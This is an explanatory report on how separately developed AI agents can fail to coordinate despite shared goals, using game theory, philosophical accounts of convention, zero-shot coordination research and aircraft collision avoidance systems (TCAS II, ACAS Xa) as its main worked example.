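# Ensuring compatible behaviour among independently developed AI agents, with aircraft collision avoidance as the test case

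## What it means for separately built agents to be compatible

Independently developed agents are designed or trained by different parties and have not practised together before they meet. Examples include a self-driving car, a language model editing code alongside other models, and the cockpit computer that works out how an airliner should avoid another aircraft. Two such agents can each do their own job well and still clash. Their compatibility depends on the combined effect of their actions, so testing each one alone is not enough to establish it.

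Two aircraft on a collision course are a simple example. Each can climb or descend. If both climb or both descend, they stay close in height and may still collide. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass safely, whichever one climbs.

| | Aircraft B climbs | Aircraft B descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft A climbs** | Danger remains | Safe |
| **Aircraft A descends** | Safe | Danger remains |

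The two safe cells contain compatible actions, meaning actions that work when taken together. Whether climbing is safe depends on what the other aircraft does. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that opposite vertical moves are always compatible, but that which turns are compatible depends on the geometry. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way (each to its own right, for example), while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. The best combination is less clear when their paths cross.

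Two pilots, or two computers, that each judge the situation well will often choose a safe pair of manoeuvres, for instance when one aircraft is plainly higher than the other, but they can also choose a dangerous pair. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe a simplified form of the rule used by the equipment that large airliners carry. The computer projects a climb and a descent, each allowing 5 seconds for the pilot to react, followed by a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 ft per minute. Both projections assume that the other aircraft continues in a straight line. The computer then picks the manoeuvre that leaves the larger gap at the closest point of approach.

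Suppose two aircraft applying that rule are at the same height, both descending at 1,500 ft per minute, 25 seconds from their closest approach. Each aircraft's computer projects that the other aircraft will continue in a straight line and lose 625 ft. If its own aircraft keeps descending at the same rate, the projected gap is zero. If its own aircraft climbs instead, it sinks 125 ft while the pilot reacts, spends about 6 seconds reversing its vertical speed with no net change in height, and then gains about 345 ft. That puts it about 845 ft above the other aircraft's projected position. Both computers therefore select a climb, and the aircraft arrive at the same height again.

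Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but their weak point is the assumption that the other aircraft will fly straight on. A cleverer assumption does not obviously help. If each computer expects the other aircraft to climb, both will choose to descend, and the aircraft will still be in conflict. The problem is even plainer when two aircraft are in level flight at the same height, because climbing and descending are then exactly equal and there is no geometric reason to prefer either. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, describes the same hazard in real equipment, where two aircraft that detect each other at the same moment may both select the same direction. The equipment handles this with a short radio message in which one aircraft rules out a direction for the other.

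### Protocols, conventions and fallbacks

That radio message is part of a protocol, an agreed set of messages and rules that specifies what each agent sends and how it responds. A protocol can make the agents' actions compatible even when both would otherwise have made the same choice. But somebody has to write it beforehand, and both agents have to implement it.

A convention can make agents compatible without any messages between them. It is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem because everyone expects it, though another regularity would have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of Americans driving on the right. Eating and sleeping are regularities but not conventions, because people have no equally good alternative to them. A convention also does not need an explicit agreement. The encyclopedia cites David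 Hume's example of two men in a boat who row in time without promising each other anything.

The modern account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* attributes to Lewis the position that a recurring coordination problem always has at least two possible conventions, of which at most one becomes the actual convention of a population. This matters for separately built agents because two developers working apart are, in effect, two populations, and each may arrive at a good convention that does not match the other's.

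*Convention for One Thought* goes further and argues that a single individual can have conventions, arbitrary patterns that help past and future selves coordinate. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself seems to be in a similar position. It can acquire a stable habit that works very well with those copies but that separately built agents don't share.

The remaining option is a fallback, an action that gives an acceptable result whatever convention the partner follows. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small game. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, but "on" could mean cat or dog, and both conventions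 work equally well if the two players share one. Alternatively, she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

Suppose Bob always guesses, and let p be the probability that he reads the light as Alice intends. Signalling is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, on average. This is more than the guaranteed 5 only when p is above 0.75. So Alice should use the light if she is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her convention, and take down the wall otherwise. If Bob is a stranger and nothing favours either reading, p is about one half and signalling is worth about zero on average.

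Neither aircraft in the table has an action that is safe whatever the other does, because climbing, descending and flying straight on each fail if the other aircraft does the same. This is a large part of why aviation depends on a protocol in the last seconds before a possible collision.

### Shared interests and opposed interests

In all these examples, the agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination. It distinguishes miscoordination from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when people would rather they did not, as when rival sellers keep prices high.

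Shared interests need not be identical. In Lewis's coordination problems, each agent strongly prefers any good outcome to any bad one and is nearly indifferent among the good ones. Two flight crews fit this description well. A crew descending to an airport would probably rather keep descending than climb, but it cares far more about not colliding.

Agents can also fail to cooperate because their goals conflict. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may understand each other completely and still fail to strike a deal because they want different prices. An aircrew that announces "I am climbing" solves its coordination problem because it has no reason to lie, but a negotiating agent that announces its final offer may be bluffing. Some cases fall in between. Two drivers meeting where the road narrows both want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first. This report is mainly about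 miscoordination, and a method that fixes it cannot be assumed to resolve conflict.

### The aviation systems

Several layers of protection keep aircraft apart. Airspace designers separate the main flows of traffic in advance. Air traffic control, which directs aircraft by radio from the ground, normally keeps them three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 ft apart vertically, according to Kuchar and Drumm. The last layer is an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), which works independently of the controllers so that a mistake on the ground does not disable it.

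ACAS relies on transponders, radio devices that automatically answer queries, usually with the aircraft's identity and height. ACAS uses the replies from nearby aircraft to estimate where they are heading. If one becomes a threat, ACAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to the pilot on how to manoeuvre, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. On airliners, RAs concern only vertical speed. An RA's direction, up or down, is called its sense. In most aircraft the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand. Pilots must follow an RA even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

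TCAS II is the older implementation of ACAS on large aircraft, and engineers wrote its logic as a long collection of rules. According to EUROCONTROL, at least 25,000 aircraft carry it. ACAS X is a newer family, and its designers computed the logic by optimisation. Katz and colleagues describe the result as a large table that scores every available manoeuvre in every situation, and the system selects the manoeuvre with the lowest score. The Xa version is for large crewed aircraft and the Xu for uncrewed ones.

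TCAS II will stay in service long after ACAS X arrives. Since an amendment in 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) has let large turbine-powered aeroplanes carry either version 7.1 of TCAS II or ACAS Xa. Many aircraft in the United States still fly with earlier versions of TCAS II, according to SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2025). Mixed equipage is the term for this situation, in which the vehicles sharing a space carry different systems, different versions of a system or none. It changes what even a fully equipped aircraft can do, as these cases from EUROCONTROL's guide show.

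| What the other aircraft carries | What an aircraft with working TCAS II or ACAS Xa can do |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | Nothing, since it cannot detect the other aircraft through a transponder |
| A transponder that does not report height | Warn the crew of traffic, at lower altitudes only |
| A transponder that reports height, but no ACAS | Issue an RA, without coordination |
| TCAS II or ACAS Xa, set to give traffic warnings only | Issue an RA, without coordination |
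| TCAS II or ACAS Xa, fully working | Issue an RA and coordinate its sense |

ACSS, Garmin, Honeywell and Rockwell Collins all sell TCAS II. Their products differ in detail, but certified units of the same version share the same collision avoidance and coordination logic. The industry standards include that logic, written in pseudocode for TCAS II and in the programming language Julia for ACAS X. In choosing between up and down, a Honeywell unit and a Garmin unit of the same version are therefore nearly copies of one agent. A meeting between TCAS II and ACAS Xa is a more demanding test of compatibility, because the two systems reach their decisions in different ways and share mainly the rules for coordinating them.

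Separately trained AI agents lack even that common core. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Hayler and colleagues point to coding software in which models from different providers work together, and to cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve that have to share a road. No standard gives all these systems the same decision procedure. In one episode of the cat and dog game, Gemini 3 Pro chose "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 read it as dog. The aviation record is therefore good evidence of what a shared protocol can achieve, but much weaker evidence about agents that have none.

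### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can prove that a clash is possible, or that a given rule prevents it under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold in real traffic. Design documents and technical standards specify exactly what conforming equipment should do, but a pilot may still disobey the advisory, or the other aircraft's transponder may not be working.

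Simulation can cover far more encounters than anyone could safely fly. Many are needed because failures are so rare. Katz and colleagues note that estimating a failure probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters, unless analysts deliberately oversample the dangerous ones. The estimate is only as good as the model of how aircraft and pilots behave. Flight tests provide a limited check on that model. The developers of ACAS Xa, for example, flew 279 scripted encounters in their two main test campaigns.

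Accident reports, such as the one on the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, can show how a particular failure happened, including human decisions that a simulation might leave out. But there are far too few of them to estimate accident rates reliably. Jet transports now have roughly one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours, or about one every nine years at the present rate of about 75 million hours a year.

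Records of upgrades show how old and new equipment worked together in the same airspace, a situation hardly anyone would create on purpose as an experiment. But traffic, training and procedures tend to change over the same years, so it can be hard to attribute an improvement to any one change. Laboratory experiments allow much cleaner comparisons, since the researcher can swap one agent for another and keep everything else the same, but they are further from real use. Hayler and colleagues call success in their small games "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the world, so failing them is more informative than passing.

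Field observation can find problems that designers did not think to test for, but it rarely shows what would have happened with different agents, and the cases that test compatibility may be a small part of the data. EUROCONTROL reports that in 80% of the cases it monitored, only one of the two aircraft received a resolution advisory. Both received one in 16% of cases, and only then did two advisories have to be compatible.

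## Why agents that each act well can still clash

Game theory can represent an encounter in which both aircraft have to manoeuvre as a small table. Each aircraft gets 1 point if they move in opposite directions and 0 if they move the same way. Aircraft A's points come first in each cell.

| | Aircraft B climbs | Aircraft B descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft A climbs** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Aircraft A descends** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

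In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria in which neither aircraft randomises: A climbs and B descends, or A descends and B climbs. They are equally good, so the payoffs give no reason to pick one over the other.

Suppose A thinks B will climb with probability q. A's expected payoff is then q from descending and 1 − q from climbing, so A should descend if q is above one half and climb if it is below. B can reason the same way about A. If each expects the other to descend, both climb, and neither could have used the payoffs to correct its belief.

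A slight preference about who does what can make coordination harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people whose phone call drops. Each would rather the other paid for the new call, so whoever waits gets 2 and whoever calls gets 1, but both get 0 if both call or both wait. There are again two equilibria, but each person prefers a different one. A descending crew that hopes the other aircraft will be the one to climb is in a similar position.

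### Lewis's account of convention

Lewis saw conventions as solutions to problems like these when they keep recurring. His definition concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in a recurrent situation. R is a convention if the following conditions hold whenever the situation arises, and if it is common knowledge that they hold:

1. All the members follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it.
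3. The members' preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike.
4. As long as no more than one member breaks R, every member wants the whole population to follow it.
5. There is an alternative, R′, that every member would want the whole population to follow if no more than one member broke it. Nobody can follow R and R′ at once.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

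A convention for two aircraft has to refer to some difference between them, because a rule like "always climb" would leave them in danger if both followed it. The rule could be "the aircraft with the lower identity number climbs", and the alternative R′ would then be "the aircraft with the higher number climbs". If one manufacturer builds its fleet around the first rule and another around the second, each fleet is safe on its own. But whenever an aircraft from one fleet meets an aircraft from the other, both climb or both descend.

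The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to Lewis's account of convention, arguing that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. His example is an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. An agent trained only with copies of itself could likewise have no evidence that an independently developed agent might behave differently.

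Other philosophers, including Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends partly on how likely a solution is to emerge. That likelihood affects how often independent developers choose the same convention. Suppose there are two possible conventions and each developer independently arrives at the first with probability r. Two developers then match with probability r² + (1 − r)². This is 0.5 when r is 0.5 and only 0.82 when r is 0.9, which still leaves almost one pair in five mismatched.

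### Self-play and cross-play

The aircraft game has a single move and no hidden information. Many other tasks take several steps, and the agents see different things. Researchers usually describe these as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own actions from its own observations, and "partially observable" means that an agent may not see the whole state of the world.

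The cat and dog game is a convenient example. In the original version, from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), Alice can also bail out at the start for 1 point, and Bob can also bail out on his turn for half a point. The table uses the notation of Hayler and colleagues.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the cat and dog game |
|---|---|---|
| M | Number of agents | Two, Alice and Bob |
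| S | Possible states of the world | Which animal is there, whether the light is on, whether the wall stands |
| Aᵢ | Actions open to agent i | Alice: light on, light off, remove the wall, bail. Bob: guess cat, guess dog, bail |
| Oᵢ | What agent i may observe | Alice: the animal. Bob: the light, and the animal if the wall is gone |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions | Every action has a certain effect |
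| R | Reward, shared by all the agents | 10 or −10 for a guess, −5 for removing the wall, 1 or 0.5 for bailing |
| γ | Discount on later rewards, from 0 to 1 | 1, meaning no discount |
| H | Maximum length of the task | One move each |

Agent i's policy, πᵢ, gives a probability for each of its actions after any history of observations and actions. The joint policy π is the set of all the agents' policies. Its score is the total reward it earns on average:

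J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᴴR_H]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance decides, such as which animal appears.

In self-play, an agent meets a copy of itself. In cross-play, it meets an agent that somebody produced separately. Let πᵢ¹ be agent i's policy in the first role (Alice) and πᵢ² its policy in the second (Bob). The cross-play score of agents i and j is the average over both ways of assigning the roles:

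J(i, j) = ½ E[J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)]

If J(i, i) is agent i's self-play score and J(i, j) is the score when agents i and j are paired, the gap for the pair is ½[J(i, i) + J(j, j)] − J(i, j). A large gap means the agents do much better with their own copies than with each other.

One agent, Cat-light, switches the light on for a cat and takes a light that is on to mean a cat. A second, Dog-light, uses the same signal for a dog. A third, Revealer, removes the wall when it plays in Alice's role, and bails when it plays in Bob's role and sees only a light. Their scores are as follows.

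| | Cat-light | Dog-light | Revealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat-light** | 10 | −10 | 2.75 |
| **Dog-light** | −10 | 10 | 2.75 |
| **Revealer** | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5 |

Cat-light and Dog-light each score a perfect 10 in self-play but −10 when paired with each other. Training can produce this pattern. When Hu and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play and then paired them up, about half of the pairings scored 10 and the others scored −10.

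With either signaller, Revealer scores 5 points as Alice and 0.5 as Bob, for an average of 2.75. Its caution protects the pair only when it moves first, because it cannot remove the wall if its partner chooses to signal.

If Bob always guesses, Alice needs to be more than 75% sure that they share a convention before she signals. Now suppose two developers each arrive at the first convention with probability r, and neither knows which convention is more common. Their agents will match more than 75% of the time only if r is above about 0.85 or below about 0.15.

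Bob can bail for half a point. If he thinks the light means cat with probability q, guessing cat earns an expected 20q − 10 points, which is better than bailing only when q is above 0.525. If he has no idea what the light means, he should therefore bail. Alice loses no points by sending the signal, but the pair ends up with 0.5 points when it could have had 5.

An agent can score lower with a copy of itself than with a different agent. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) define a convention as a set of strategies that work well together, and find these sets from a table of cross-play scores like the one above. They point out that one of their methods assumes that two agents with the same convention are compatible, which can fail if the agents must take different roles and nothing tells them who takes which. In the aircraft game, for example, two copies of "always climb"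 score 0, while "always climb" and "always descend" score 1 together, so the gap is negative. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo cars that hesitated at a narrow passage because each was trying to let the other through.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026) note in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a drop in score after agents change partners shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where the agents used it. A developer who wants to repair the mismatch needs another way to find that out.

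### Ways to avoid a clash, and what each one needs

An agent can help avoid a clash by telling the other what it will do, but only if the other knows what the message means. Alice's light works physically as a signal, but it fails because she and Bob never agreed on its meaning. Bertrand Russell raised a similar difficulty about language itself, which people could hardly have founded at "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders". Messages also take time and can cross. If both crews announce a climb at the same moment, they still have to decide who changes course.

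A public difference between the agents can break a tie. Identity numbers work if the two numbers differ, both agents know both numbers, and both apply the same rule to them. Collision avoidance systems use the aircraft's transponder addresses this way. Hu and colleagues found that their training method could settle on either equilibrium in a one-step game like the aircraft one. Putting the players in a fixed order also removes the ambiguity, but a different order may produce a different policy, so the developers would have to agree on the order too.

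A public difference can help even when interests partly conflict. In the game of Hawk-Dove, two people want an item worth 2. If both share, each gets 1. If only one fights, that person gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets one half. The economist Robert Sugden showed that "fight if you already have the item, otherwise give way" is an equilibrium. This rule isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because a person who fights would rather that everybody else gave way.

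Agents may also coordinate without a message or an identity number if one option stands out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. This works only if the agents see the same labels and find the same thing striking. Hayler and colleagues show how easily alphabetical order can go wrong, even though it seems like a natural choice for cats and dogs. One agent lists "on" before "off" and so pairs "on" with cat. Another treats "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so it pairs "off" with cat. In German, the order of the animals is reversed, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Two options can also stand out for different reasons, as when one lever gives a slightly higher reward than the rest and another has a big red arrow on it.

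*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced the term "zero-shot coordination" for cooperating with a new partner at the first meeting. It identifies symmetry as one cause of failure, because agents have no good way to choose the same option when the options are alike in every way that matters. Its training method, other-play, discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between such options.

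If the task has a fallback, an agent can use it without guessing what the other will do. In the stag hunt, the standard example, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hares gets 1 whatever the other does. The philosopher Seumas Miller argued that hare hunting cannot be a convention under Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter has no preference about what the other person hunts. The same indifference makes hare hunting a good choice with a stranger.

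How sure an agent must be before it gives up the fallback depends on the stakes. If success pays g, failure pays b and the fallback pays f, relying on a convention is better only when

p > (f − b) / (g − b)

This gives a threshold of 0.5 for the stag hunt and 0.75 for the cat and dog game. If a wrong guess lost 1,000 points, the threshold would be about 0.995. So the worse a clash would be, the more valuable a fallback becomes. But the aircraft have no fallback in the last seconds before a possible collision, when the loss would be greatest.

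### Random offsets over the ocean

Randomising independently is a poor answer to the climb-descend problem. If each aircraft tosses its own coin, they choose the same direction half the time. Repeated tosses would help, since the chance of matching five times in a row is only about 3%, but aircraft seconds from each other have no time for that. A coin that both can see is much better, because they can agree that heads means A climbs and B descends, and tails means the reverse. This requires both aircraft to see the same signal and interpret it the same way. Robert Aumann developed this idea and called the result a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light is an everyday example.

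Private coins work much better when agents have many options and only need to avoid picking the same one. Crews crossing the North Atlantic make such a choice. Modern navigation keeps aircraft very close to the centre of their route, so if an error puts two of them at the same height, they are likely to be on the same line too. *Implementation of Strategic Lateral Offset Procedures*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, explains that less reliable navigation used to spread aircraft sideways, which made a collision after such an error far less likely.

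Strategic lateral offsets restore some of that spread. Crews fly along the centreline or up to 2 nautical miles to its right. They once had three options: 0, 1 or 2 miles. According to *Strategic Lateral Offset Procedure (SLOP) While Within Oceanic Airspace* (2019), they may now choose any tenth of a mile in that range, which gives them 21 options. SKYbrary's *Strategic Lateral Offset* adds that crews should choose at random and that airlines must not prescribe a regular choice. If an airline did, its aircraft would line up with one another again. Aircraft without automatic offset capability stay on the centreline.

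If every crew picked each option with equal probability, two aircraft going the same way would share a line one time in three under the old options and one time in 21 under the new ones. Two aircraft going opposite ways each move to their own right, so they move away from each other. They would share a line only if both chose the centreline, which would happen one time in 9 under the old options and one time in 441 under the new ones. Neighbouring lines under the new options are only about 600 ft apart, so aircraft on separate lines may still be uncomfortably close.

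The method also works when only some crews use it. *Strategic Lateral Offset Procedure*, from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), gives a generally accepted estimate that 33% uptake halves the collision risk. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If one third of crews split equally between offsets of 1 and 2 miles and the rest stay on the centreline, the chance that two aircraft share a line is one in two when they fly the same way and four in nine when they fly opposite ways. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, use of the procedure over the North Atlantic rose from 2% of flights in 2005 to 10% in 2007 and later to about 40%.

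Crews are meant to choose the offset distance at random but always offset to the right. An aircraft 1 mile to the left of its route is on the same line as an oncoming aircraft 1 mile to the right of its own. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that some crews did offset to the left, which had no adverse effect on safety but suggested that they had not fully understood the procedure. So even though this method needs no messages, it depends on a convention. It is also only an extra margin in case something else goes wrong, according to the ICAO manual quoted by Code7700, a website for pilots. Improving the odds is useful for that purpose, but a one-in-two chance of both aircraft choosing the same direction would be unacceptable in the final seconds before a collision.

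### When messages may not arrive

A protocol can do much better than chance, but its messages may get lost. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses the consequences through the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. Neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

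General A sends a messenger to General B with the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know this, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B does not know whether the confirmation arrived. A would not attack without it, so B cannot safely attack either. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would not know whether that message arrived.

No number of further messages solves the problem. The proof is by induction. If no messages are delivered, B does not know about the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the other one must attack even if that message never arrives. So k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

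The generals cannot coordinate their attack because they cannot reach common knowledge of it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message adds at most one of these levels. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack needs common knowledge of the attack, and that messages cannot create it when delivery is uncertain. A protocol can therefore ensure that no general attacks alone only if neither general ever attacks.

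Reliable delivery does not entirely remove the difficulty. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) considers a message that always arrives within a time ε but doesn't include the time it was sent. Each further round of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another ε, so Alice and Bob never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond. A time stamp and perfectly synchronised clocks would solve this, but real clocks always differ a little.

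People do coordinate, though, despite this result. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) objects that the usual models predict failure in situations where it would be rational to coordinate. He blames the models' assumptions, especially that the agents have common knowledge of their own rationality. His objection undermines the idea that sensible agents must always behave like the two generals, though it leaves the proof intact.

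Practical protocols provide less than certainty. Fagin and colleagues describe a weaker goal in which the agents act within a time ε of each other. If messages always arrive within that time, A can attack as soon as it sends the order and B can attack on receiving it. If messages can disappear, even this is impossible to guarantee, and the protocol can only make failure unlikely. If each copy of a message has an independent 10% chance of going missing, sending three copies reduces the chance of losing them all to one in 1,000, and sending six reduces it to one in a million. Repetition helps only against independent losses, because a broken transmitter would stop every copy.

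Designers can also put shared rules into the equipment before it enters service. Halpern and Moses compare this kind of shared knowledge to the meaning of a red light among licensed drivers, who don't need to confirm it at each junction. The knowledge is less dependable when aircraft are equipped differently, because each must first determine which rules the other follows.

Two aircraft have an easier task than the two generals in one respect. A general who attacks alone loses, but an aircraft that climbs while the other flies level can still avoid a collision. It only needs to be certain that the other aircraft won't climb too. One message that rules out a climb can achieve this, even if the sender never learns that it arrived. The aircraft are worse off in another respect, because the generals can stay safe by never attacking, while two aircraft on a collision course cannot wait for certainty.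 Their equipment must choose a direction even when no message comes.

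## How collision avoidance systems agree on opposite manoeuvres

TCAS II and ACAS Xa can each choose a direction, or sense, without hearing from the other aircraft. According to EUROCONTROL, the computer checks for a complement message from the other aircraft before choosing. If one has arrived, the computer selects the opposite sense to the sender's. Otherwise, it selects the sense that best fits the geometry. After issuing an RA, it sends complement messages of its own.

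The vertical part of the message, the VRC, is a prohibition such as "do not pass above". An aircraft that has chosen to pass above sends this prohibition to the other aircraft, which can still descend, level off or refrain from climbing. The message also indicates whether the sender expects to cross the other aircraft's height. Transponders send the message on the same two radio frequencies they use for ordinary queries and replies.

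### One encounter, second by second

Suppose one airliner is in level flight above 20,000 ft and another is climbing towards it at 2,000 ft per minute. They will collide if neither changes course. At this height, TCAS II normally issues an RA about 35 seconds before the closest approach. If its own aircraft is level, though, it waits until the other is within 700 ft vertically or 25 seconds from reaching the same height. The delay gives the climbing aircraft time to level off unprompted, and means that the climbing aircraft's TCAS will usually alert first.

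The table applies these thresholds to two aircraft with TCAS II, ignoring some of the safety margins in the real logic.

| Seconds to closest approach | Climbing aircraft | Level aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | About 1,170 ft below the other, with no message received. Its computer projects a gap of about 1,540 ft if it descends and 250 ft if it climbs, so it selects the downward sense. Levelling off is enough, and the crew hears "Level off, level off". The first "do not pass below" message goes out. | Receives the message. No RA. |
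| 34 to 31 | The message goes out again every second while the crew reacts. | No RA. |
| 30 | The crew begins to level off. | No RA. |
| 26 | Level, about 930 ft below the other. | No RA. |

EUROCONTROL says that if the climbing crew responds promptly, their aircraft will probably stop climbing more than 700 ft below the level aircraft, which will then not need an RA.

If the climbing crew does nothing, its aircraft is about 830 ft below the other and still rising with 25 seconds left, so the level aircraft's computer declares a threat. The computer has already received a "do not pass below" message, so it considers only the upward sense. A climb at 1,500 ft per minute would leave a gap of about 460 ft if the other aircraft kept climbing. That is less than TCAS II's 600 ft target at this height, but the system's first instruction cannot be a stronger climb, so the crew hears "Climb, climb".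 Their aircraft also starts sending "do not pass above", which confirms to the other aircraft that the two senses are opposite.

Both computers reassess the situation every second. The one in the climbing aircraft can strengthen its RA from levelling off to descending, and the one in the level aircraft can increase the climb rate in its RA from 1,500 to 2,500 ft per minute.

Receiving the message sometimes triggers the second RA earlier. If the sender's manoeuvre will cross the receiver's height and the two aircraft are close enough in range, the receiver's TCAS II treats the sender as a threat even if the sender does not yet meet the height test.

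In Katz and colleagues' simpler account, the aircraft with the lower transponder address always chooses first. In EUROCONTROL's more detailed version, the first aircraft to detect the threat chooses first, and the address settles ties and later changes of direction. The detailed version better explains what happens when aircraft detect each other at different times, because under the simpler rule an aircraft that had detected the threat might have to wait for one that had not.

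### When both aircraft choose at once

Occasionally two aircraft declare each other a threat at the same moment, before either has received a message. In the earlier example, the two airliners descending at the same height would both select a climb, and each would then receive a message with an instruction not to pass above the other.

If two aircraft have both chosen to climb and both reverse, they will both descend and be no better off. The system therefore uses their transponders' 24-bit addresses to decide which one reverses. The aircraft with the lower address has priority and must keep its choice to climb. The other aircraft's computer detects the clash and switches to a descent.

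The reversal can come on the next processing cycle, about a second after the first RA. The crew hears "Climb, climb" and then "Descend, descend NOW". Crews have 5 seconds to begin responding to a first RA, so they may not have started to climb when the reversal comes. They have only 2½ seconds to begin responding to a reversal, and they should change their vertical speed more sharply, at ⅓ g instead of ¼ g.

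To break the tie, only the priority aircraft's message has to get through. The other aircraft then reverses, even if all its own messages are lost. If only the other aircraft's messages arrive, the priority aircraft does not respond to them, because it is not allowed to reverse to settle a tie. The clash then lasts until a message from the priority aircraft gets through, or until the priority aircraft's computer detects from the other aircraft's movement that the climb is not working.

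A change of direction for that second reason is called a geometric reversal. The priority aircraft can make one per encounter with each intruder, and the other aircraft must follow. TCAS II must wait at least 5 seconds before making a geometric reversal, but it can reverse immediately to break a tie. ACAS Xa also lets the aircraft with the higher address make a geometric reversal if the priority aircraft has not yet issued an RA, so an encounter can occasionally include two geometric reversals, though this is rare. The rules for these reversals have changed, most notably after the Überlingen collision.

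The tie-break depends on every aircraft having its own address. Authorities assign addresses to individual airframes, but EUROCONTROL mentions reports of a few aircraft flying with the wrong one programmed in. If two aircraft share an address, the tie-break fails and neither system responds to the other aircraft, because each ignores any track with its own aircraft's address. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, excludes malicious duplication of addresses from the scope of its *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020).

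### What each aircraft decides alone

The two aircraft agree on little beyond opposite senses. Each computer sets the strength of its own RA, which is how much the crew must change vertical speed. TCAS II selects the least disruptive RA that still gives an adequate gap, which ranges from 300 to 700 ft depending on height. It calculates this by projecting the other aircraft's current path. The complement message does not specify how hard the other aircraft will manoeuvre.

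In the example, the level aircraft's computer advises a climb on the assumption that the other aircraft will keep rising. If the other crew levels off instead, the gap will be larger than necessary. This wastes some height and may disturb air traffic control, but neither aircraft has to rely on the other's manoeuvre to create the gap.

EUROCONTROL says that the word "coordination" may mislead because it suggests negotiation, and describes the exchange as "merely a straightforward announcement of intent". The receiving aircraft notes the message but does not reply, and it cannot propose a different arrangement, such as continuing its own climb. EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards* (2020) describes current systems as coordinating through queries on one frequency and transponder replies on the other, so there may be some exchange between the radios, but the receiving computer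 still does not accept or refuse the sender's choice.

The sender gets a kind of confirmation if the receiver later issues an RA and sends a complement message of its own. But in most recorded encounters only one aircraft receives an RA, so the sender gets no such confirmation. It repeats its message for as long as the threat lasts and monitors what the other aircraft does.

A complement message also continues to bind the receiver when the sender's crew disobeys its own RA. Suppose one aircraft has an RA to climb and its message bars a second aircraft from passing above it, but the first crew descends. The second aircraft's computer can still select only downward manoeuvres until one of the systems reverses its RA. EUROCONTROL warns that the second aircraft's system may then be less effective than if the first had carried no collision avoidance system.

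Katz and colleagues describe a more ambitious scheme called global coordination, in which the aircraft share all their sensor measurements and select the best joint action. This would give better manoeuvres in principle, but it is difficult when the measurements are very uncertain. Having one aircraft choose and the other adapt is easier to implement and needs less computation and communication.

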